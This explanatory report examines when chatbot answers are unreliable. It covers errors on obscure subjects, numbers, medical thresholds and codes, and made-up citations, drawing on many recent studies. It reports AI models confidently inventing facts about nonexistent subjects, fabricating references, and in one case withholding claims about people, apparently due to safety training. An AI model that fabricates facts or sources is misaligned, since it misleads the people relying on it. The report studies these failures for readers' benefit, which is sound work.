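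Some of the resulting expectations were badly off. People who saw Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, solve an economics problem became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on a nearly identical one.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs matched what the models could do. The score rises when people are confident about questions the model gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong, and a weight sets how much the wrong answers count. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. When the weight was set for a cautious user, who would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure of its answer, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scored best, at 0.392. The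 researchers conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

This evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. At the 99% setting, nearly all the weight falls on questions that a model gets wrong. Because the final score is divided by the total weight, it is roughly people's average doubt about those questions. On that reading, people would have been a little over 60% confident on them for every model, and GPT-4 was worse than Alpaca by only a point or two. With 500 sampled pairs of questions per model, part of that difference could be chance. The score also gives GPT-4 almost no credit for failing fewer questions. The calculus example shows that a stronger model *can* do worse when people use it, but these numbers don't show that GPT-4 did so by much, if at all.

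As of 2026, a model's success on one question is still a weak predictor of its success on the next. In Humanity's First Exam, the correlation between a model's results on different versions of the same task was only 0.09 to 0.20 for the twelve best models. In 61% to 85% of the tasks where one of these models failed at all, it failed on only one version and got the other three right on every try.

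Suppose a model gets 94% of versions right and the correlation is 0.15. After you see it get one version right, the chance that it gets another right rises only to about 95%. After you see it get one wrong, the chance falls to about 80%. People are therefore right to react more strongly to a wrong answer than to a right one, because you learn more from a failure when failures are rare. But they would be wrong to dismiss the model on all similar questions, since it would still get about four out of five right.

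Asking the same question again is also a weaker check than it seems. Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in getting whole families right came from versions that a model failed on all six tries. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try and would have been right at least once in four tries just 97.9% of the time, so when it failed once, it nearly always failed again. Rephrasing the question, as some of Choi and colleagues' students did, may work better, because models often fail one version of a task and get the others right. However, the versions in this test didn't always have the same answer.

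### Whether mistakes on easy tasks put people off

If people expect a model to manage easy tasks, a mistake on an easy task should reduce their trust more than a mistake on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at Microsoft Research with 577 US adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a chain of three boxes to larger diagrams with forks. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

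Participants then bid for the opportunity to use the tool themselves on eight new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules gave them an incentive to bid what an opportunity was worth to them. Average bids fell from 27 cents among people who had seen one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

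The bids followed the error rate only loosely. Someone who cared only about the average payoff and expected the tool to perform as it had in the demonstration would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain why they bid less than 45 cents after one error. It doesn't obviously explain why their bids dropped by only 6 cents when the tool's failures rose from one in ten to five in ten.

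People may have noticed whether the tool's errors were on easy or hard diagrams, even though their average bids were similar in both cases. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less on the simple ones and more on the complex ones, and end up with the same average. Anthis and colleagues compared averages over all eight diagrams, so their main result can't show whether participants did this. In a questionnaire about how useful people expected AI to be, errors on easy diagrams did lower expectations more than errors on hard ones. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. People who follow AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already knew that a model can fail at simple tasks.

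## Obscure people, places and works

People are often advised to distrust a chatbot's claims about little-known subjects because they may be made up. Results from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues support this advice for older models, since models up to GPT-4 answered questions about cities less accurately as the cities became less well known. Newer evidence is more mixed, and part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as obscure.

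A *long-tail entity* is a person, place or work that a model's training text seldom mentions. When subjects are ranked by number of mentions, a few have a great many and a long tail of others have hardly any. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on knowledge that is rare because of its language, region, specialist field or period. It reports that on CPopQA, a test about holidays, models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse on important events in regions such as Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. A festival that millions of people celebrate can therefore be a long-tail subject for a model.

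### Why rarity should matter

Kalai and colleagues' theory links errors about birthdays to the share of birthdays seen once. It is based on a method for estimating how much is missing from a sample.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about 50 famous people who each appear many times, and 200 are about 200 people who appear once each. The people who appear once account for 20% of the statements. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the next birthday from the same source would belong to someone new. So if users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about a fifth of their questions will be about a birthday the model has never seen. A guess is right about one time in 365, so a model that always answers will get about 20% of the questions wrong, even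 if it remembers all 250 birthdays.

The errors in this example are all on birthdays missing from the text. Birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing. A real model may also fail to retain a fact that appeared once in its training text. Badhe and colleagues explain that a rare fact changes the model only slightly during training, and later text can overwrite the change.

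The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share seen once, w is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from the actual frequencies. With 100 million statements and a share of 20%, the two middle terms take off about two percentage points, which leaves 18% minus δ. With only 1,000 statements the third term is greater than 1 and the formula guarantees nothing, so the small example gives the idea but not the proof.

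The proof assumes that each question has one right answer, unrelated to the answers to other questions, that the training text contains no errors, and that users' questions resemble those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains mistakes or the questions are unusual. The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated, but users can benefit when this assumption fails. A model that answered "I don't know" whenever it lacked a fact would be poorly calibrated (a large δ), and the proof would no longer guarantee errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore call these errors inevitable only for base models, which have had only the first stage of training. When a model lacks a fact because it is rare in the training text, later training affects whether the model guesses.

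Many facts about obscure subjects are also easier to predict than birthdays. A model with no training data about a particular Bavarian village can still correctly place it in Germany. But guessing what is typical can also cause errors. In an example from Badhe and colleagues, a model might describe someone born in 18th-century France as a peasant because that is the most likely answer. This would be right for most people of the time, but probably not for those whom users look up.

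### From PopQA to confident errors

PopQA, a set of questions that Alex Mallen and colleagues published in 2023, is the classic demonstration that rarity affects accuracy. Each question comes with its subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, and the models of the time did worse on subjects with few views.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used 12,509 PopQA questions and 9,758 trivia questions to find out when small models are confidently wrong. They compared five base models with versions that had also been through later training to follow instructions, all without web search. An error counted as confident if the model had given the words of its answer an average probability of at least 95%. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors on the 22,267 questions, and the tuned versions made between 560 and 2,061. (The paper's tables disagree about the exact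 counts, but for all five pairs the increase is at least about tenfold.)

Confident errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 page views a month. This fits the theory well, because the base models already lacked knowledge of these subjects and tuning made them more confident in the answers they gave anyway. But these models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading chatbots, so the result may not apply to those chatbots.

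Huang and colleagues also checked how close the models came to the right answer. On the trivia questions, whose subjects tend to be better known, the first piece of the right answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among the model's candidate words. On PopQA it typically ranked 16th for Qwen3-8B and 42nd for Mistral-7B. So when these models were confidently wrong about an obscure subject, they were seldom close to the right answer. Sampling again didn't help much either, because Mistral-7B gave the same wrong answer about 68% of the time.

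### Invented subjects and half-known ones

If a model makes up more when it has less information about a subject, it should do worst on subjects that don't exist. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, apparently without web search. The comparison uses 200 of them, 100 about works of art and 100 about research papers. In each group, 50 questions were about invented items and 50 about real but little-known ones, such as paintings from local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question was about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another was about which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an invented work by an invented artist, Aisha K. Belmonte.

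Models tended to decline questions about invented items and to answer questions about real ones incorrectly. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training text, whereas a little-known painting leaves a faint one, enough to prompt a guess. This is a hypothesis, but both groups of questions used the same templates, so harder questions about the real works don't explain the difference. The tendency to guess also varied by model. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning on, especially on little-known items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

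Whether questions about invented paintings are riskier than questions about real, little-known ones depends on whether you count errors per question or per answer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gets 100 questions of each kind. It declines 80 of the questions about invented paintings and answers 20, all wrongly, since there is no right answer. It declines 30 of the questions about real paintings, answers 30 correctly and gets 40 wrong. The real paintings produce twice as many wrong answers, but a reader who sees only the answers will find that 57% of those about real paintings are wrong, compared with 100% of those about invented ones.

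A chatbot is more likely to give a false answer when asked about a half-known subject than about an invented one, although the answers it does give about invented subjects are more often wrong. Half-known subjects are usually the bigger worry, because people mostly ask about things that exist. An invented subject might get into a conversation through a misremembered name or an earlier false claim, and then any specific detail about it is wrong. The experiment also shows a weakness in testing whether a chatbot bluffs by asking it about something made up, as some users might, because a chatbot can pass that test and still guess about a real local painter.

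Some models invent facts about subjects that don't exist. Giordano and Razniewski asked three models for all known facts about 100 made-up subjects, including the Valdora Strait and an underground railway in Dresden, and told them to return an empty list if a subject was unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 listed 213 claims about 22 of the subjects. Llama 4 Scout listed 617 claims about 91. DeepSeek V3.2 listed claims about only 43, but made 1,944 of them, an average of 45 per subject.

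Some of these claims may just restate the name, for instance that the Valdora Strait is a strait. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which people and projects models recognise, guards against this by giving a model credit only for a specific fact that nobody could guess or work out from the question. By the same standard, if you tell a model that someone is a Danish ceramicist, an answer about their Danish ceramics isn't evidence that the model recognises them.

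A model may have no information about an obscure subject beyond its name. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) examined the inner workings of Phi-2, a small older model, as it completed sentences about real and made-up inventors and scientists. The researchers found related facts for the real people, such as alternating current for Tesla, but only junk and fragments of the name for the made-up ones. Phi-2 still completed the sentences about made-up people confidently.

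### When a model lists less

Giordano and Razniewski's results on real subjects complicate the rule in a different way. In June 2026 they sorted Wikipedia subjects into three groups by how many statements Wikidata, a free database of facts, has about them: fewer than 20, 20 to 49, and 50 or more. They asked three models to list all the facts they could about 200 subjects from each group, and checked the claims against collected web pages.

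| Model, no web search (June 2026) | Measure | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

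GPT-5.4 covered much less of what was known about unpopular subjects, but the claims it did make were almost as reliable. About 24% of its claims about the least popular group of subjects were not supported by the web pages, compared with 21% for the most popular group. With 1,000 claims checked per group, a gap that small could be due to chance. Readers therefore have little reason to trust this model's claims less when the subject is obscure.

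The rule that obscure subjects are riskier fits DeepSeek V3.2 better. The model's chance of making an unsupported claim was 49% in the two less popular groups and 37% in the most popular one. Even so, the choice of model mattered more than the subject's popularity, since DeepSeek did worse on popular subjects than GPT-5.4 did on unpopular ones. Llama 4 Scout's precision also varied little with popularity, but only because it was poor in every group.

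These figures don't cover the most obscure subjects, because every subject had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements. Most local painters wouldn't meet that threshold. The instructions may also have helped the models avoid errors, since they said that five or ten facts could be enough for a less popular subject and that the models could return nothing if they didn't know it. Few people include such instructions when they ask a chatbot a question.

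The form of the request may also explain why GPT-5.4 looks safe here while models did badly on the little-known paintings in Fan and colleagues' study. A model given an open-ended request can stick to facts it can recall reliably. When someone asks for a painting's dimensions, the model can only answer or decline. If this is right, "What do you know about this artist?" is a safer question than "When did she move to Lisbon?", although no experiment here compares the two directly.

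Claims about people may need more care than claims about places or works. In a separate test in September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski compared ten kinds of subject, again without web search. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 subjects of any other kind. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that its safety training makes it withhold claims about people. The web pages supported 82% of the claims it did make about people, the same as for places and somewhat less than the 89% for works of art. For DeepSeek V3.2, the pages supported only 35% of claims about people, compared with 51% for places and 48% for works of art. They contradicted 15% of its claims about people and neither confirmed nor contradicted another 50%, so its true error rate for people could be from about 15% to 65%.

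### Obscure details and familiar names

The seen-once argument is about how often a fact appears, not how famous its subject is. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout each gave a different plausible but wrong title, and a different wrong year. Models seldom make this mistake about Einstein's dissertation, because many texts mention its title. But many details of famous people's lives are rarely mentioned, and the person's fame doesn't make models more reliable on those.

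In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure separately whether a model knows a subject and whether it knows the details. They asked 25 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, to write a 200-word overview of a randomly chosen subject and include three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. The models apparently answered from memory. Software checked whether each answer broadly matched the subject's description and, if it did, looked for the three facts.

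Small models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, often described the wrong thing. They failed the first check in 55% of the answers they attempted, compared with 12% for large commercial models. The difference on details was smaller, with large models' failure rate about 25 percentage points below the small models' rate of roughly half. GPT-5, the best model overall, failed the first check 8% of the time but missed 24% of the details when it passed. Robertson and colleagues conclude that large models are good at identifying the subject but still weak on specifics.

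That 24% isn't an error rate in the usual sense, because facts that GPT-5 left out counted as wrong along with those it misstated. The subjects were also random Wikidata entries, not celebrities. Still, the result is a reason not to trust the model on a detail just because its first few sentences about a subject you know are right. They show that it has recognised the subject, but it may not know the detail.

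*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models with questions about pairs of scientists and found fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, although one might expect a famous name to lead a model to a wrong answer. The error rate was 8.2% instead of 13.5% for a GPT model at high reasoning effort, and 17.4% instead of 34.2% for a Claude model at low effort. The researchers conclude that a strong association between a name and something in the question, such as an institution, an award or a field, misleads models and can outweigh the detail that should settle the answer.

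An example from Giordano and Razniewski looks like this kind of error. In a preliminary run, GPT-5.4 wrongly named Bruce Goff as the architect of the little-known Donald L. Conner House and wrongly placed the house in Norman, Oklahoma. Goff was a well-known architect who taught in Norman, so each error makes the other more plausible, and a reader who knew something about Goff might find the answer more convincing. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right architect and address. Claude Opus 4.6 listed only five claims and left out the architect.

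### How far web search helps

Search should help most with obscure subjects, since one good page can supply a fact the model never learned. It works well when a page states the answer outright. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test of hard, short factual questions. But they still found many errors with search on in their own longer conversations, where a model has to find and report more than one fact.

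Their coding results come closest to testing how search affects errors on rare and common subjects, though the subjects are programming languages rather than people and places. Without search, 35% of GPT-5.2-thinking's replies about Elixir, a less common language, contained an invented package, function or similar error, compared with 30% for Python. With search, the figures were 18% and 11%. For Claude Opus 4.5, search made little difference on Python (20% without and 22% with), but the model's error rate on Elixir rose from 23% to 32%. Each language had only about 150 replies, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Search roughly halved GPT-5.2-thinking's errors on Elixir, but there is no sign that it closed the gap between the two languages for either model.

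For obscure people, places and works, the first few search results may not contain the relevant detail. When Giordano and Razniewski collected web pages on 100 Wikipedia subjects, the first 20 pages contained on average only 41% of the information in the first 200. The pages may also be about someone else with the same name, a mistake common enough that the grading rules in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* specifically exclude it. An answer can then be about the wrong person even if a real source supports every word of it.

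## Numbers, dates and codes

People have two opposite intuitions about numbers in a chatbot's answer. One is that language models are especially likely to get numbers wrong, so a reader should check them first. The other is that an exact number is a good sign, because nobody would write 41.7% without looking it up.

### Why exact figures are convincing

People treat precision in other people's answers as a sign of knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes experiments in which volunteers thought geography "experts" were more confident when their answers had more digits. In a game modelled on the TV show *The Price Is Right*, volunteers preferred advisers who suggested a price like $63 to those who suggested $60.

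Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 112 Americans to estimate what shops pay for a DVD drive. When a retailer gave its selling price as $30, people guessed on average that the drive had cost the shop $8.20 less. When the retailer gave the price as $29.75, they guessed only $4.70 less, so their estimates stayed closer to the precise price. The effect vanished when people believed that a computer program had worked out the price by averaging several shops. Zhang and Schwarz explain that listeners expect a person, but not a program, to have a reason for giving an exact number.

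It's hard to say which of these results applies to chatbots, because a chatbot is a program that writes like a person, and none of these experiments used one. The effect also doesn't always appear between people. In a Danish survey experiment, the 1,505 participants generally had no more confidence in precise political and economic figures than in round ones.

If readers do take precision as a sign of knowledge, chatbots can easily mislead them. People tend to round figures they aren't sure of, but a language model can write an exact figure whether or not it has learned the fact. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong answers about Kalai's birthday were all exact dates. With web search on, an exact figure may well come from a real page, but readers have to open the page to confirm that.

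### How often numbers were wrong in 2023

Two studies of models from 2023 support the idea that numbers are risky. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) introduced HalluEntity in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* It is a set of 157 biographies that an early version of ChatGPT wrote without web search. They marked which words belonged to false statements. In one sentence, the model got a man's birth date right (9 March 1941) but his birthplace wrong.

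Of the number words, 36.2% were wrong, only slightly more than the 33.6% of ordinary nouns and 30.9% of proper nouns. The rate for words in people's names was just 13.4%, but this is an unfair comparison because the prompt already contained the person's name, so the model often only had to repeat it. Numbers made up 4.4% of the text, and nouns and proper nouns together produced about seven times as many wrong words as numbers did.

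*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) reports a much bigger difference. Its dataset, AuthenHallu, contains 400 real conversations from April to August 2023, each with two questions and two answers. Annotators found a hallucination in 31.4% of the 800 answers. The rate was 60% both in conversations that began with a maths or number problem and in those that began with a question about dates, times or the calendar.

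These are rates per answer, so they don't mean that 60% of the numbers were wrong. Ren and colleagues also count an answer as a hallucination if it doesn't address what the user asked. The 400 conversations cover 24 topics, an average of about 17 each, so the rate for any one topic is uncertain. The age of the models is a bigger problem. The conversations come from 25 models, but 46% are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and only about five are with GPT-4.

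The figure for dates also covers different tasks. "When did the war end?" requires recalling a date, whereas "How many days until 1 March?" requires a calculation, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

### Four kinds of number

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. The question "How many people in Norway have it?" calls for a *recalled statistic*. Without web search, the model must recall the figure or guess, as it must for most dates. The question "If 2% of a town of 38,400 people have it, how many is that?" calls for a *calculated result* (768), which the model can work out even if it has never seen that number.

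The answer to "Above what heart rate does the European guideline count an episode?" is a *threshold* that a particular document sets. A model can copy the threshold if it has the document, but if it works from memory it might confuse it with the threshold from an earlier edition or for a different condition. Finally, the answer to "What is the code for this condition in medical records?" is an *arbitrary identifier*. As with a phone number, nobody could work out its digits from what it refers to.

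### Calculated results

People used to have good reason to distrust AI arithmetic. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, to add pairs of numbers and write only the answer. They set 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without a tool, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most already made some errors at 20 digits.

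Many of the errors were slips a person might make with pencil and paper. Sometimes a model carried a 1 when the digits in a column added to only 9, or failed to carry when they added to 10. Sometimes it misaligned the two numbers, as if one had an extra zero at the end. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because software splits long numbers into groups of three digits before the model processes them.

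Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided most of these problems when it could run code. The remaining errors occurred when it did not use the code or miscopied the result.

Newer models do far better even without a tool. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 problems on 31 October 2026, with 20 at each length. The numbers had 10 to 1,000 digits in the sums and 2 to 20 digits in the multiplications. The models in the table could reason before answering, and the description of the test mentions no calculator or code.

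| Model, reasoning on (October 2026) | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (of 60) | Sums of 300 and 1,000 digits (of 40) | Multiplications (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 37 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 36 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 27 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 20 | 120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 99 |

The top three models made no mistakes on the 180 problems that didn't involve sums of 300 digits or more, though a perfect score on 180 problems is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.6%. Hardly anyone adds 300-digit numbers, so these models are reliable enough for most users' everyday calculations. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got a very long sum wrong, they gave a complete answer that looked like a correct one. Most of Gemini's failures, and most of those by the open models, came from reaching the limit on reply length.

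Part of the improvement since the Google test probably comes from letting the models reason. In that test, Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right without writing out any reasoning, but even the leading models can't do five-digit multiplication this way. A chatbot's fastest mode may therefore be much worse at arithmetic than its slower ones, unless it runs code.

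Small models are also still unreliable when they answer immediately. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five of them 16,991 multiplications, none harder than a three-digit number times a four-digit one. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right and Llama-3.2-3B only 25.0%. Qwen's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, which would be about 160 for 312 × 47 (14,664). A reader making a rough mental estimate would catch a misplaced decimal point but not an error this small.

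A model can do arithmetic perfectly and still calculate the wrong thing. Mohsenvand trained a very small model to do column arithmetic without errors, and then to use it when a question in a conversation required it. The model still set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems. Leading models presumably do this less often, but checking which numbers and formula they used still makes more sense than redoing the multiplication. General distrust of AI arithmetic is out of date for leading models that reason or run code.

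### Thresholds from a document

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026), Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory. A second model compared the claims in the answers with the guidelines and flagged apparent contradictions. The researchers reviewed everything it flagged, and a doctor confirmed 59 distinct errors.

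| Type of error | Number | Share of the 59 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numeric threshold, such as a dose or cut-off | 25 | 42.4% |
| Recommendation too strong, too weak or reversed | 14 | 23.7% |
| Wrong official grade for a recommendation or its evidence | 8 | 13.6% |
| Wrong group of patients | 6 | 10.2% |
| Content attributed to a part of the guideline that doesn't contain it | 6 | 10.2% |

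These figures are shares of errors, so they don't show that thresholds are four times as risky as attributions. Nobody counted how many thresholds GPT-5.4 got right. Its answers probably contained many thresholds, because the guidelines are full of them and the model was instructed to be specific about them. The second model may also have detected conflicts between two numbers more easily than recommendations that were slightly too strong, which would raise the share for thresholds further.

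The audit is more informative about what the errors look like. Most were near misses. The doctor, who did not know the second model's verdicts, also checked 100 claims it had accepted and found five wrong. Two of the five, from different answers, gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Masimov and colleagues call this "drift", in which the model remembers a value from an older guideline or a neighbouring threshold. A reader who knows roughly what a heart rate should be would have no reason to question 175.

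So a wrong threshold can look just as plausible as a small model's wrong answer to a multiplication problem, but recalculating won't reveal the error. A reader has to check the guideline to find that 175 should be 170. GPT-5.4 answered without the guideline, so the audit doesn't measure how often a model miscopies a threshold from a document it does have.

### Codes and other identifiers

There is evidence on how well models recall arbitrary identifiers and how well they copy them. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on SNOMED CT, which gives each medical concept its own numeric code. In one version of the test, the models received hospital discharge notes with the relevant phrases already marked and had to supply each phrase's code from memory.

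| Model, no retrieval (2026) | Nonexistent codes, of all codes given | Nonexistent codes, of distinct codes | Codes that match the reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 38.2% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 34.5% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 52.5% | 38.8% |

The first two columns differ because a model repeats some codes many times. If it gives the right code for high blood pressure 90 times and invents ten other codes once each, invented codes make up 10% of all its codes but ten of its 11 distinct codes. The first column shows how likely the next code is to be invented. Across all the versions without retrieval, 11% to 19% of all codes didn't exist. Between 18% and 54% of distinct codes were *invalid*, which means they broke the system's formatting rules and so could never exist.

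Nearly all the invalid codes had the wrong last digit. In SNOMED CT this is a check digit, calculated from the other digits to catch typing errors. Simple software could therefore reject most of the invented codes, although they would look plausible to a person reading them.

Such software can't catch a real code assigned to the wrong concept. About 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's codes existed but didn't match the reference label. That figure is less reliable than the ones for nonexistent codes, which don't depend on the labels. Most of the labels came from commercial software made by Born and colleagues' own company, Emtelligent, and they acknowledge that the labels favour their product. Some of the models' codes may also have been reasonable alternatives.

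How common a concept was in medical notes barely predicted how often the models invented a code for it (correlation −0.04). Some of the worst results were for routine blood tests, such as MCV, which measures the average size of red blood cells. A model's training data can include a lot of text about a blood test but very little that gives its SNOMED CT code. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a code from a different coding system instead, and occasionally that code was correct in that system.

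Invented codes almost disappeared when the models could choose from a list. In this version, the models picked out the phrases themselves, a search found five possible codes for each phrase, and the models chose one. GPT-5.2 gave no nonexistent codes and the two Claude models gave one each, so these models seem able to copy an identifier reliably. But only 16% to 20% of the results matched the reference labels, compared with around 70% when the models picked out the phrases and wrote the codes from memory. The right code may often have been missing from the list.

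### Recalled statistics and dates

Statistics and dates that a model recalls from memory are probably the numbers most readers see most often, but the measurements that separate them from other claims are old. HalluEntity's 36.2% is for a model from 2023, and current models know much more. AA-Omniscience's results reflect that improvement, but the test also covers claims without numbers, so it can't show whether a current model is worse at remembering numbers than names.

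People still have good reason to treat recalled figures differently from calculated ones. A calculation question usually contains all the information the model needs, so more reasoning can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If a model never learned when a bridge opened, reasoning may narrow down the decade but usually can't supply the exact date. More effort can even make results worse, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 listed facts from memory in Giordano and Razniewski's study.

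People still have reason to distrust figures an AI recalls from memory, even if numbers turn out to be no riskier than other details, but distrust of its arithmetic is out of date. Web search can supply a missing figure, though the figure may have changed since the page was published.

Many numbers in an answer are partly recalled and partly calculated. Suppose the nurse doesn't give the town's population, and the chatbot uses a recalled figure of 52,000 when the real one is 38,400. It then calculates 2% correctly and reports 1,040 people with atrial fibrillation instead of 768. Checking the multiplication wouldn't reveal the error. The nurse would have to look up the population, which the answer may not mention.

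## Citations and links

Chatbot users tend to suspect that AI makes up references, as some of the students and academics in the interviews had seen it do, and to feel safer when an answer links to a real page. These two intuitions concern different kinds of error.

A *reference failure* is a citation whose source doesn't exist or whose details are wrong. One paper from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cites an article called "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of the major databases found no such article.

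A *content-grounding failure* is a citation of a real source that doesn't say what the model claims it says. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The model got the citation details right, but SimpleQA is meant to contain questions whose answers don't change over time. A reader who looked up the title would catch an invented source but miss this kind of error.

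### References from memory

People have been suspicious of AI-generated references since ChatGPT's early years. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, traces research on the problem back to Walters and Wilder, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics. They looked up all 636 references by hand and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated.

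Later tests don't show a steady improvement. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. Their software searched academic databases and the web for every title and found no match for half of the roughly 332,000 references. The share without a match ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%. Allowing web search in some of the prompts made no consistent difference, perhaps because a model could fill in the list without using it.

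Few people ask for 30 references at once, and a model that has to complete a list may invent references when it runs out of real ones it can produce. The prompt also contained some example papers, and every reference that Grok 4 Fast gave on artificial intelligence was invalid, mostly because the model had combined pieces of those examples.

Naser separately audited ten models, apparently without web search, in four fields that included structural engineering and AI. The results show how much the error rate depends on what counts as a match. Software compared 69,557 references with three databases and gave each up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A reference needs 80 points to count as real under the strict rule and 65 under the looser one. A reference with the right title, half the right authors and the wrong year would pass only the looser rule.

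| Model, from memory (2026 audit) | Failed the strict rule | Failed the looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 56.8% | 22.8% |

A model with web search checked 75 of the references that passed only the looser rule and classified 71 as real. The failure rate under the looser rule is therefore closer to the share of invented papers, and most of the gap between the columns comes from real papers cited with wrong details. Those references are also failures, but a reader can usually still find the paper.

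By either rule, Claude 4.5 Haiku did worse than the model it replaced, while GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini's 11% is far below the 51% that Xu and colleagues measured for the larger GPT-5, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often a chatbot will invent a reference in an ordinary conversation. The ten models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any, so the problem won't come up in many conversations.

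The date on a reference is a strong clue to whether it is valid. In Xu and colleagues' test, 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, and the rate climbed with the year of publication to 99% for those dated 2025. The models' training data included few or no papers from 2025, so their references for that year were mostly guesses. All ten of Naser's models also did worse when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" references than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. The failure rates under the strict rule were 74% and 55%. (Both are higher than most of the rates in the table, apparently because they come from only some of the prompts.) A chatbot without search is most likely to invent references when someone asks for the latest research.

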